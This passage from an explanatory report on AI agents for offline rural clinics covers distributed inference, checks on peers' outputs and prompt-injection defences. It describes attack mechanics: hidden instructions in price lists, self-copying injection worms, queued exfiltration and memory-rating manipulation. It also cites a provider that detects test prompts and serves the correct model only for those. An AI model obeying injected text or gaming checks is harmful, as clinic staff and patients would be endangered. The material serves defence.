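Servers can drop out when people close their laptops or when radio links fail in bad weather. In Petals, the user's machine keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. If a server disappears, the user's machine finds another with the same layers and sends it all the earlier inputs so that it can rebuild the cache. For LLaMA-30B after 8,000 tokens, those inputs would total about 53 MB even with Petals' compression, and sending them at 20 Mbit/s would take about 21 seconds. The nurse would notice a pause, but the agent wouldn't have to restart its task.

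This works only if another peer holds the missing layers. In Parallax, each peer publishes its speed and network delays every second or two, and a peer's entries expire soon after it leaves. If the remaining machines no longer cover the whole model, the scheduler assigns the layers again. Tong and colleagues found that this planning took under 10 ms with 256 graphics cards. A machine that takes on new layers also has to load their weights, which takes much longer. Without the internet, it needs to have those weights on disk already.

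A chain works only when all its machines are available, so longer chains fail more often. If each machine is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, a chain of four is complete 81% of the time and a chain of 22 only 32%. Keeping every group of layers on two machines raises the figure for the chain of four to 99%. But neighbours' failures aren't independent, since one power cut can shut down every machine in the valley.

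### Checking a peer's results

A peer can return a false result to save money, to influence the answer, or by mistake. It might run a smaller model than it promised, or round the weights more heavily. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an evaluation of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some had only a 61 to 72% match with the reference version's tool-calling behaviour. A dishonest peer that runs the whole model could also add its own instruction to the prompt, and that instruction would never pass through a filter on the clinic's laptop.

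Giving the same work to two peers and comparing the results can expose errors, but it doubles the computation and fails if the two collude. Honest peers can also produce different results, because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which token is most probable, and every later token depends on that one. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most probable token.

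Checking only a random sample costs less. Suppose a trusted machine repeats 5% of a peer's outputs. A peer that always cheats has a 95% chance of getting away with each output, so the chance of catching it within n outputs is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is about 51% after 14 outputs, 90% after 45 and 99% after 90. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with text generated on untrusted machines, adds payments for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Because the owners don't know which outputs will be checked, they have a financial incentive to be honest about all of them.

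The formula assumes that a check always detects a false result and that the peer can't predict the checks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that recognises known test prompts and uses the right model only for those. When *VeriLLM* (2025), a checking system for decentralised networks, lowered its sampling rate from 1% to 0.2%, the share of cheating it missed rose from under 0.01% to 1.6%.

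Random checks work well against a peer that cheats all the time to save electricity, but poorly against one that tries to change a single order. If a peer returns correct outputs for a year and then falsifies one, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of catching it. The clinic should therefore check every output that would lead to a payment or a change in treatment before the harness acts on it.

### Fingerprints of the computation

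Checking takes less computation if the peer supplies some evidence of its work. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints the output of the model's last layer. Every 32 tokens, the peer records the 128 largest numbers and their positions, and encodes them in 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. Because it already has all the tokens, it can process them together, as it would a prompt, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

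The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. In tests, results from honest machines with different hardware and software differed in the approximate size of at most 28 of the 128 numbers. When the team secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, at least 67 differed. A limit of 38 differences separated the two groups without error.

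But a valid fingerprint does not prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest peer could write its own order for the wrong medicine, run that text through the correct model and submit a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a cheap model writes the text and the expensive one only produces the fingerprint. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says such fingerprints prove that someone could reconstruct the computation, not where the text came from.

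Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by also checking how the peer chose each token. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, using numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, the peer and the checker should nearly always pick the same token, and in the team's tests more than 98% matched. A peer that wrote its own order would produce tokens the model would not have picked. The method also distinguished a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

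All these checks need a trusted machine that can run the model, but the clinics are sharing machines because none of them can run it alone. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this requirement. The peer commits to its intermediate results with a short code that it can't later change, and the checker asks for proofs about a few selected layers. The checker doesn't need a graphics card, and the team measured less than 1% extra time for the peer on LLaMA 2. The assurance is statistical and depends on which layers the checker selects.

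A chain also requires a way to find out which peer was at fault. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that each server could deposit a pledge and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its inputs and outputs. Anyone who found a wrong result could then claim the pledge. But a hash changes completely if even one number does, so ordinary rounding differences would look like fraud. Clinics that wanted to identify the culprit would need a check that tolerates these differences, such as a TOPLOC-style fingerprint each time one machine passes its result to the next.

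Zero-knowledge proofs offer much stronger mathematical evidence that a computation was correct, but they are far too slow for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

### Hiding the prompt from the machine that runs it

A peer that returns correct results can still read the patient records in the prompt. Encrypting the links between peers keeps outsiders from reading the records, but each peer has to decrypt what it receives before computing with it. Borzunov and colleagues warn that peers running a model's first layers can recover the prompt from their inputs, and advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a separate private network.

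Keeping the first layers on the nurse's laptop makes the prompt harder to recover. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model between a trusted local device and one untrusted server, and notes that systems such as Petals do not have privacy as a main goal. The peer that runs the last layers can work out each token of the reply, because anyone can download the final step of an open-weight model. Keeping both the first and last layers on the laptop still doesn't guarantee secrecy, because the numbers that pass through the middle layers depend on the prompt.

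Some processors offer better protection by running a program in an enclave, an area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't normally read it. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor with this feature. The user's laptop and the enclave first agree on an encryption key. The enclave then proves, using keys the manufacturers built into the chips, that the hardware is genuine and runs the expected software. This step, called attestation, also makes it harder to substitute a different model. The laptop sends the encrypted prompt only after attestation, and the enclave decrypts it inside the protected area.

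The enclave loses little speed because it computes with ordinary numbers. Averaged over batch sizes, requests per second fell by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters but only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

The user still has to trust the chip makers and the software inside the enclave. Biderman and colleagues ran their prototype on Microsoft's Azure with some closed software, so they admit that their demonstration requires trust in Azure. Physical attacks are a bigger concern for volunteers' machines, because a volunteer can work on one at home for months, while a data centre can control who touches its machines. In 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with a device fitted between the processor and its memory.

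Protected hardware also has practical limits for the valley. The H100 is an expensive data-centre chip. The prototype contacted services run by Azure and Nvidia during attestation, so a disconnected version would need another way to check the chips' certificates.

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because a peer could compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But each number becomes a much larger encrypted object, and every multiplication adds noise that the computer must periodically remove, which takes a lot of computation. Secure multi-party computation instead splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to several machines, which must exchange messages many times for every token. If one token took 100 exchanges of 50 ms, the network delay alone would be five seconds. Biderman and colleagues describe existing methods of this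 general kind as either lowering quality or running several orders of magnitude slower. At 1,000 times slower, a token that normally takes 45 ms would take 45 seconds.

For now, the clinics should send patient records only to machines whose owners already have permission to see them. They could use a wider network for tasks that use only public material, such as translating a medicine's information leaflet.

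### Sharing records without a server

The clinics mostly need to share ordinary data, such as stock lists and orders, which is much easier to spread over many machines. Each clinic keeps a complete local copy, edits it as needed and exchanges changes when a link is available. The difficulty is combining changes that two clinics made independently.

Suppose the clinics share a store with ten boxes of antibiotics. While the link is down, North Clinic takes two and changes its copy of the count to eight, and South Clinic takes three and changes its copy to seven. If the later change replaces the earlier one, both copies will show seven or eight boxes, but the store has five.

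A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids this by storing data in a form that every copy can merge with the same result. Here, each clinic records the total number of boxes it has taken and never changes the other's total. To merge two copies, the software keeps the larger number for each clinic:

| | Taken by North | Taken by South | Boxes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's copy | 2 | 0 | 8 |
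| South's copy | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Both after merging | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The merge rule works because merging copies in a different order, or merging the same copy twice, gives the same result. Once two clinics have received the same changes, they have the same list, even if the messages arrived late, out of order or more than once.

Different kinds of data need different rules for merging copies. A shared set of orders can keep every order that either clinic added. When the software deletes an item, it has to leave a marker, or an old copy could bring the item back. If two nurses change the same patient's allergy note, keeping only the later version gives every clinic the same note, but that note may be missing an important allergy. For conflicts like this, it is safer to keep both versions and ask a person to reconcile them.

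Two clinics that can't reach each other directly can use store-and-forward messaging, in which a machine between them keeps each message until it can pass it on. A courier with a memory stick can do the same job. Each message needs a unique number so that the receiving harness doesn't carry out the same order twice, and an expiry date so that it doesn't act on an outdated request.

The receiver also needs to know who wrote the message. Each clinic can create a pair of keys, keep the private one and give the public one to the others, ideally in person. It signs each message with the private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key, without the internet. A machine that passes the message on can't change it without invalidating the signature, but it can still read the message, so the sender should also encrypt anything confidential.

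A signature proves that someone used a particular key, but not that the message is true or safe. An agent compromised by a prompt injection will still sign the attacker's text with a valid key. Messages signed by a stolen laptop will also be accepted until the other clinics stop trusting its key.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) argues that an open network of agents would need, besides a common protocol, ways to register and find agents, to vet what they offer, and to establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. Five clinics whose staff know each other can do much of this by meeting once and exchanging keys, but strangers on a global network would need institutions to do it.

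### Two orders for the last box

Merged records can agree and still describe a situation that should never have happened. Suppose a regional depot has one box of antivenom left, and both clinics' copies of its stock list show this. The link between the clinics then fails, but each can still send messages to the depot by courier. At 9:00, North's agent orders the box for a patient with a snake bite. At 9:20, South's agent orders the same box for another patient.

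When the link returns that afternoon, the software merges the two sets of orders. Both copies then contain both orders and show −1 boxes available. The CRDT has made the clinics' records match, but there is only one box to fill the two orders.

The clinics could add a rule that the earlier order wins. Both copies would then mark South's order as cancelled, if the laptops' clocks were right. But South's nurse may have stopped looking for antivenom at 9:20, and the depot may already have sent the box to South because that courier arrived first. Changing the record wouldn't recover the box or the lost hours. No merge rule could prevent this, because merging happens after both agents have acted.

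To prevent it, the clinics have to coordinate before they act, for example by letting only the depot confirm orders. Until the depot confirms an order, the harness should label it "requested" and tell the nurse to keep looking elsewhere.

Another way is to divide the stock in advance. If the depot has ten boxes, each clinic could be allowed to order five while disconnected. Neither could take the other's share, though one might run out while the other still had boxes left. If there is only one box, only one clinic can be allowed to order it while disconnected, and the other has to telephone or wait for the link to return.

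The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If two clinics both order the last box of printer paper, one can cancel its order afterwards. For antivenom, the harness should not treat an order as final without a confirmation or a reserved share, whatever the model outputs.

### Decentralised does not mean offline

A decentralised system has no central server, but it may still need the public internet. The test servers for Petals were on two continents. Each time a model runs, *VeriLLM* records two transactions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. If the valley's only outside line failed, the clinics would lose both kinds of service, just as they would lose ChatGPT.

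| Arrangement | Needs a central server? | Works when the valley's outside line fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by one company | Yes | No |
| Layers spread over volunteers worldwide | No | No |
| Inference checked through a public blockchain | No | No |
| Layers spread over the valley's own machines | No | Yes, if together they hold every layer |
| Larger model on one clinic's computer | Yes, a local one | Yes, while that computer is reachable |
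| Stock list copied to every clinic | No | Yes, and the copies merge when the clinics reconnect |

To make the local arrangements work, the clinics should use their time online to download the model weights, exchange public keys and make sure their machines can find each other without an outside directory. Each clinic should also keep a smaller model that fits on its own laptop, because the links within the valley can fail too.

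## What disconnection removes from a prompt-injection attack, and what it leaves

When the valley's internet connection fails, an outside attacker can no longer reach the clinic's assistant. This makes some attacks impossible and slows others. But a hidden instruction in a price list already on the laptop works as well as before.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send that data out.

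It is easy to accidentally give an agent a way to send data out. Any tool that makes web requests can put stolen text in the address it requests, even if the tool is only meant to load images. A link in the agent's reply can also contain stolen text, which is sent out if a user clicks it. A single tool can meet several of the conditions for an attack. An email tool, for example, can read private mail, receive messages from strangers and send replies.

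Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave, so the model remained as likely to follow injected instructions as before. Cutting the internet connection is a more thorough version of the same fix.

### The Rule of Two

Willison's conditions cover only theft, not attacks that change an order. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such attacks too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

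- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, an order or a setting. A new session starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

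Both lists include untrusted text. Meta adds sensitive systems, such as the program that places orders, to Willison's private data, and adds changing state to his sending data out. Willison tells people to avoid the combination entirely, while Meta permits it under supervision.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomes the wider rule but objects to Meta's original diagram, which labelled any two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user, so an agent without B could change things only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. By Ayzenberg's reading, the clinic's stock list counts as sensitive although it contains no secrets, so an assistant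 that reads price lists and edits the stock list has all three properties.

Saved notes make it harder to count properties by session. If the assistant takes a note from a price list on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, untrusted text has entered Tuesday's session even though nobody opened a new document.

The table applies both lists to the clinic's assistant in the four arrangements described earlier.

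| Arrangement | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out | Way to change state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Yes | Yes, on the courier's memory stick | Only on a stick that someone carries away | Yes |
| Local with occasional connection | Yes | Yes, in stored files and downloaded mail | Yes, when the line returns | Yes |
| Local network of peers | Yes | Yes, including neighbours' messages | Yes, to neighbours, and further if one of them has a line | Yes |
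| Computation spread over many owners | Yes | Yes, and a peer can add text to the prompt | Yes, and peers can read the prompt itself | Yes |

The assistant has all three of Meta's properties in every row, because it can change orders and records without an outside connection. The air gap makes a difference to Willison's conditions only if someone checks what is on the memory stick before it leaves.

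### What an attacker loses

A disconnected agent can't open a web page that an attacker changed this morning. To find out how common prompt injections are on the web, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion public web pages each month. They looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand.

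Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and a trap that sent agents to a page of text that never finished loading. A few were meant to steal data, and several sites contained instructions meant to make an agent delete every file on the user's machine.

Google considered these attacks unsophisticated and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the better methods researchers published in 2025, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count of the pages, so the clinic can't use its figures to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter one. The archive also leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found live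 injections on public websites in a separate search published the same week.

Disconnecting from the web therefore protects the clinic from a growing but still crude source of attacks. It does much less against someone who writes an injection specifically for the clinic and puts it in a price list. Even the crude attacks can get in if the clinic keeps an offline library, because a saved web page may include hidden text. An agent that reads an injected instruction to delete files can follow it without a connection.

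The attacker also can no longer receive data immediately. For example, a web request with a patient's name in its URL fails while the connection is down.

Disconnection also deprives attackers of feedback. An attacker who can reach an agent online may see how it responds and try again with different wording, but one who hides text in a courier's files may wait weeks to learn anything. The clinic shouldn't rely much on this, because its model is open-weight, so an attacker can download it, run it with a similar harness and practise until an injection works.

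### The ways in that remain

Every useful assistant needs new text, and a disconnected one gets large amounts of it from files, people and devices. The table shows how each of these routes could carry an injection, and one harm that the injection could cause without an outgoing connection.

| Way in | Example at the clinic | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A price list contains a hidden line | The assistant orders ten times too much |
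| Synchronised mail | The laptop downloaded a stranger's message before the line failed | The assistant deletes the appointment list |
| Removable media | A courier brings recall notices on a memory stick | A summary leaves out one batch |
| Sensor input | A camera reads text from a delivery label | The assistant changes the vaccine fridge's temperature |
| Peers' messages | Another clinic's agent sends a stock request | The assistant reserves antibiotics for a false order |
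| Stored memory | A note from last month gives a false delivery address | The assistant uses it for every later order |

A document on a memory stick can carry an injection in ordinary text, so the stick can be dangerous even without a virus. Meyer and Larmanjat warn that agents which also accept voice, pictures and video can be attacked in more ways, and that small devices may lack the power to run several layers of security filters.

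Stored memory is a problem because it lets an attack take effect later. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which planted false memories in an agent 98.2% of the time even though the attacker could only send it queries. The share of attempts that later caused harm could be lower. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so a clinic that chose its assistant by benchmark scores would know little about this risk.

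### Harm on the spot

Meta treats misinformation in an agent's reply as a less serious result of prompt injection and did not design its rule to prevent it. That may be reasonable for a travel assistant, but at the clinic a wrong dose on the screen could injure a patient.

Physical equipment adds another kind of harm, which Meyer and Larmanjat call a "prompt-to-physical" exploit. Their example is a robotic arm that tries to move outside its safe range. If the clinic's assistant can adjust the vaccine fridge, an injection could spoil the vaccines without sending anything to anyone.

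Disconnection can make these harms worse. Staff who suspect a recall notice is false can't check it online, and they can't restore deleted records from a backup in another city until the connection returns. A supplier who would have telephoned about a strange order may not see it for days.

### Data that leaves later

A clinic with an occasional connection probably queues its outgoing messages, and an injection can use the queue. The theft might work like this:

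1. On Monday, with the line down, the assistant reads a supplier's letter. Hidden text tells it to send the patient list to an address for "delivery audits".
2. The assistant reads the list and writes the message. The mail program puts it in the queue with the week's orders.
3. On Thursday the line returns, and the mail program sends everything in the queue.

The model doesn't need to run on Thursday, so a filter that checks only its new prompts would miss the theft. The harness may also have shortened the conversation by then and dropped the letter. Without a log, staff might never find out why the message existed.

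The delay does give the staff three days to catch it. For an email agent, Meta suggests allowing messages only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Someone at the clinic could review the queue before the laptop reconnects, but Meta warns that people may approve things blindly, and a long list of routine orders makes that likely.

A list of trusted recipients can also go out of date. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agents. Attackers could spend $5 on an expired web domain that was still on the approved list and have customer data sent there. A laptop that has been offline for months can't check whether a supplier's domain has a new owner.

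An attack can leak data without sending it to a suspicious address. The assistant could write patients' names in the comment field of a genuine order or in the clinics' shared stock list. The synchronisation software would then copy the names to every clinic as part of its normal operation, and deleting them from one copy wouldn't undo the disclosure.

### Injections that copy themselves

An injection that reaches one assistant can spread if the assistant includes it in messages to other assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an early example, Morris II, in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). It targeted email assistants that store incoming mail in a searchable database and look up relevant messages when they write new ones.

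The attack starts with one email. The recipient's assistant stores it, and later retrieves it while drafting a message to somebody else. The injection makes the model include the injection itself in the draft, along with private details from other emails. When the new recipient's assistant stores that message, the cycle begins again. In a slightly simplified form of the paper's notation:

G(harmless text + j + r + m) → harmless text + j + r + m + p

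The injection contains text that gets the model to obey, an instruction to copy the injection, and an instruction to do something harmful. The model's output repeats all three and adds the result, such as a list of stolen details, so the output can attack the next model in the same way.

The team tested this in a laboratory on an email assistant they had built. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote ten emails a day would infect about two others a day, as long as it kept writing to uninfected ones.

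Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the software still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. A clinic could interrupt this sequence by not adding outsiders' messages to the searchable database until someone has read them.

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for similarities between a model's input and its output, since a worm has to copy itself from one to the other. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate messages. At that rate, a clinic sending 200 messages a week would have about three held back by mistake. The detector would not help against an injection that changes an order without copying itself.

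A prompt injection can spread between agents without email. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested chains of agents with different jobs, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent might read a document, another fetch records and a third write code. The injection contained a task for each agent and a section where agents could add data before passing the injection on. The agent that read the document could infect the one that fetched records, which added the records to the injection, and the coding agent could then send them out.

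When each agent saw only part of the conversation, an injection that didn't copy itself had difficulty spreading beyond two agents. A self-copying injection could spread further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the whole conversation. Limiting what agents saw of each other's messages therefore helped somewhat but didn't stop the spread.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns where agents met and talked in random pairs. They began by rewriting one agent's instructions, so the simulation shows how an infection spreads rather than how it gets in. In the smallest town, all 10 agents were infected after an average of 4.7 turns. In a town of 50 it took about 10.7 turns, a little over twice as long for five times as many agents. The infection spread quickly at first and then slowed, because infected agents mostly met others that were already infected.

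Whether the infection lasted depended on the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated the injection 1.94 on average. When the team added a sentence to the injection telling any model rating it to answer 10, the average rose to 10. Without that sentence, the infection died out after three turns. An agent that relies on a model to rate its memories therefore gives an attacker some control over which memories it retrieves.

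GPT-4o also copied the injection more accurately than GPT-3.5 did, so a better model can spread an injection more accurately once an attack succeeds. Telling the receiving agent which agent had written a message lowered the attack's success rate by only 5% unless it was combined with other defences. The clinics' digital signatures would have the same weakness if the model decided what to do with them.

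### Tests with newer agents

Later research has moved from email assistants to agents that people run on their own machines. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between copies of OpenClaw and persists on them. Each copy keeps a folder of text files on its owner's computer, including one for its personality and one for its operating rules. An injection that changed the rules file could keep influencing the agent after the original message was gone.

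*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that also uses stored files but can spread between different agent programs, so the clinics would gain little protection from each choosing a different one. It also finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, because an agent may obey what it reads. Conventional security often treats reading as the safer permission.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a broader test of 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four defences in the system's design reduced this to 4.2%. At the lower rate, an attacker who sent 24 injections would still expect about one to work. Six agents in one system are also easier to protect consistently than laptops belonging to five clinics.

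*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a worm in an isolated virtual network. The worm was malicious software that used a locally hosted language model to work out how to break into each new machine. When it took over a computer with a graphics processor, it installed a copy of the model there, which could then direct copies of the worm on weaker machines. The worm didn't spread by prompt injection, but it matters to the valley because it could keep adapting with no internet connection, using any clinic laptop that can run a good model for the nurses.

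There is much less evidence of self-copying injections outside laboratories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* lists 21 incidents, including AgentHopper, a worm for coding assistants, and ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that could copy itself and persist. But the list also includes Morris II and Prompt Infection, which researchers tested only in their own systems, so it isn't a count of attacks on real victims. The Cline attack described earlier reached thousands of computers, but it spread through an official software update rather than from agent to agent.

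### OpenClaw and the claim that local means secure

Running an agent and its model on the same machine can keep private data from a model provider, because no outside company needs to see the prompts. People sometimes conclude that a local agent is secure in general, and OpenClaw is a good test of that claim.

OpenClaw meets all of Willison's conditions once its owner connects it to an inbox and chat services. It can also change files and settings, so it has all of Meta's properties. Replacing a hosted model with a local one would change none of this, because the attacker's email would still arrive in the same inbox and the reply would still leave by the same route.

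Ordinary flaws in programs that can read the owner's disk also put private data at risk. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites two official security advisories for OpenClaw, one about a flaw in a messaging connection that allowed access to any local file and the other about a flaw in how OpenClaw copies media files into its sandbox. Extensions that owners add from a public marketplace may also be malicious.

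A local agent can even be at a disadvantage. Willison notes that OpenAI can watch for new kinds of attack across its whole user base, so a successful method should work only briefly. Nobody does this for a program that runs separately on thousands of private computers, and an offline machine can't receive a warning.

Disconnecting OpenClaw from every network would block new messages from strangers and stop it from sending anything out. The program would also lose most of what makes it useful, and any injection already in its files would still be there the next time it ran.

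## Training and filtering the model against injection

An injection on the clinic's laptop does harm only if the model follows it. Developers try to prevent that by marking untrusted text in the prompt, training the model to ignore instructions in that text, or using a second model to screen for attacks. All three methods can work without an internet connection.

Researchers judge such defences by the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. This rate depends on the attack as much as on the defence. A static test uses the same prepared injections against every defence, while in an adaptive attack the attacker knows the defence and designs injections to defeat it. Some defences stop nearly all the prepared injections but almost none of the adaptive ones.

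### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that show the model which text to trust. The Frontier Model Forum also describes techniques that transform the untrusted text so that its origin stays obvious throughout. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Repeating the request adds little overhead on a laptop. If the harness repeats a 50-token request after each of 20 documents, the prompt grows by 1,000 tokens, which take up about 66 MB of cache in Qwen3.8 27B.

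Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that prepared injections succeeded against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as steps that an access rule required before the agent could do what the user had asked. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which does little against an injection that claims to serve that request.

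A clinic could also write its own screening rules into the standing instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested such rules on phishing emails rather than on prompt injection. One kind of rule told the model to compare the sender's domain with the domain of any link. It worked well until the attacker registered a domain and used it for both the sender address and the link. The share of phishing emails the models caught then fell by up to half. Narrow rules also reduced some models' detection of ordinary phishing by up to 19 percentage points.

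### Training the model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy ranks the roles in a prompt by priority, and developers train the model to respect that ranking. If a price list contains an instruction that conflicts with a nurse's request, the model should follow the request, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

*SecAlign* (2024) trained models to prefer answers that ignore instructions planted in data, though the team did not consider this a complete solution on its own. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, improved the method. They put untrusted text in a separate role called "input" and made training examples automatically:

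1. They took a request and its data from a public collection, such as a request for a recipe with the word "omelette" as the data.
2. They inserted another request into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. They had the original model answer the recipe request without the injection. This was the good answer.
4. They had it answer the yoga question alone. This was the bad answer.

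In 90% of the examples, the inserted request appears as plain text, half the time before the data and half the time after it. The other 10% put a fake answer before the request, so that it looks like the start of a new turn in the conversation. The training method, direct preference optimization, then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good | x) ÷ π₀(good | x)) − log(π(bad | x) ÷ π₀(bad | x))])

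Here x is the prompt with the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to give the good answer, or less likely to give the bad one.

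The earlier method damaged the models' ordinary abilities. It always placed the injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, completed 59.8% of the ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo test before this training and 6.2% after it. Varying the injection's position and training on the model's own answers fixed the problem.

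The table shows how the improved method affects three models, using only static attacks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, such as managing files and messages, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker wants. SEP tests whether the model's written answer follows an instruction hidden in the data.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
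| Qwen3 4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% | 97.3% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 98.9% → 6.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% | 99.7% → 4.0% |

Only Llama 3.3 70B showed a large gain in completed tasks, and the team can't fully explain it. The smallest model's low attack success rate on AgentDojo before training may be partly due to its limited ability, since an agent that fails at most of the user's tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's too.

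The trained model needs no extra memory or time when it runs, but the training is beyond a clinic's means. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6 27B with a successor to this method, which took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. The clinic would have to download a model that somebody else had trained, and somebody would have to repeat the training for each new model. Both teams turned off Qwen's reasoning for training and testing, so the results may not hold with reasoning on. They may also not hold for a 4-bit version, because rounding changes the weights that the training adjusted.

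The method relies on the harness to label untrusted text correctly. For example, if the harness loads a saved note with the standing instructions, any injection in that note gets the highest rank.

A model that ignores every instruction in a document might also ignore a supplier's note that insulin orders need a separate form. Some evidence suggests that this loss is small. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the data is supposed to change what the agent does next, Qwen3.6 27B completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after Chen, Peng and colleagues trained it against injection.

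### Screening with a second model

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case safe and suspicious. It can check documents before the agent reads them, or tool calls before the harness carries them out. Most of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested are versions of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model. The standard BERT has about 110 million parameters and takes up 0.22 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

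False alarms are a bigger problem, because an effective injection can look like ordinary office text. One that got past a classifier from the company Protect AI described a new policy that required deleting a tracking file to reschedule a meeting. A classifier strict enough to catch this would also hold back many genuine letters about procedures, and someone at the clinic would have to read them.

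The clinic could instead ask its main model to judge each document. This uses no extra memory for weights but takes longer. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that an injection can manipulate the judge too. When a security decision needs a model, they would show it only short, structured records, such as a proposed change to the agent's plan, and never the raw document.

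A defence called MELON screens actions by running the model twice. The first run handles the nurse's request and records the tool calls. The second run replaces her request with a harmless one that asks for a summary of what the tools returned. If the second run produces any of the same tool calls, those calls probably came from an injection in the documents. Running the model twice could roughly double the wait for an answer on a laptop.

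### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a study in which they attacked twelve defences. Most of these had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes injections, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the highest-scoring injections to propose more. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts while another scores each result from 1 to 10. In the reinforcement learning attack, the model that writes the injections also learns from its scores. Gradient attacks use the target's weights to calculate which tokens to change, but the team found these attacks unreliable.

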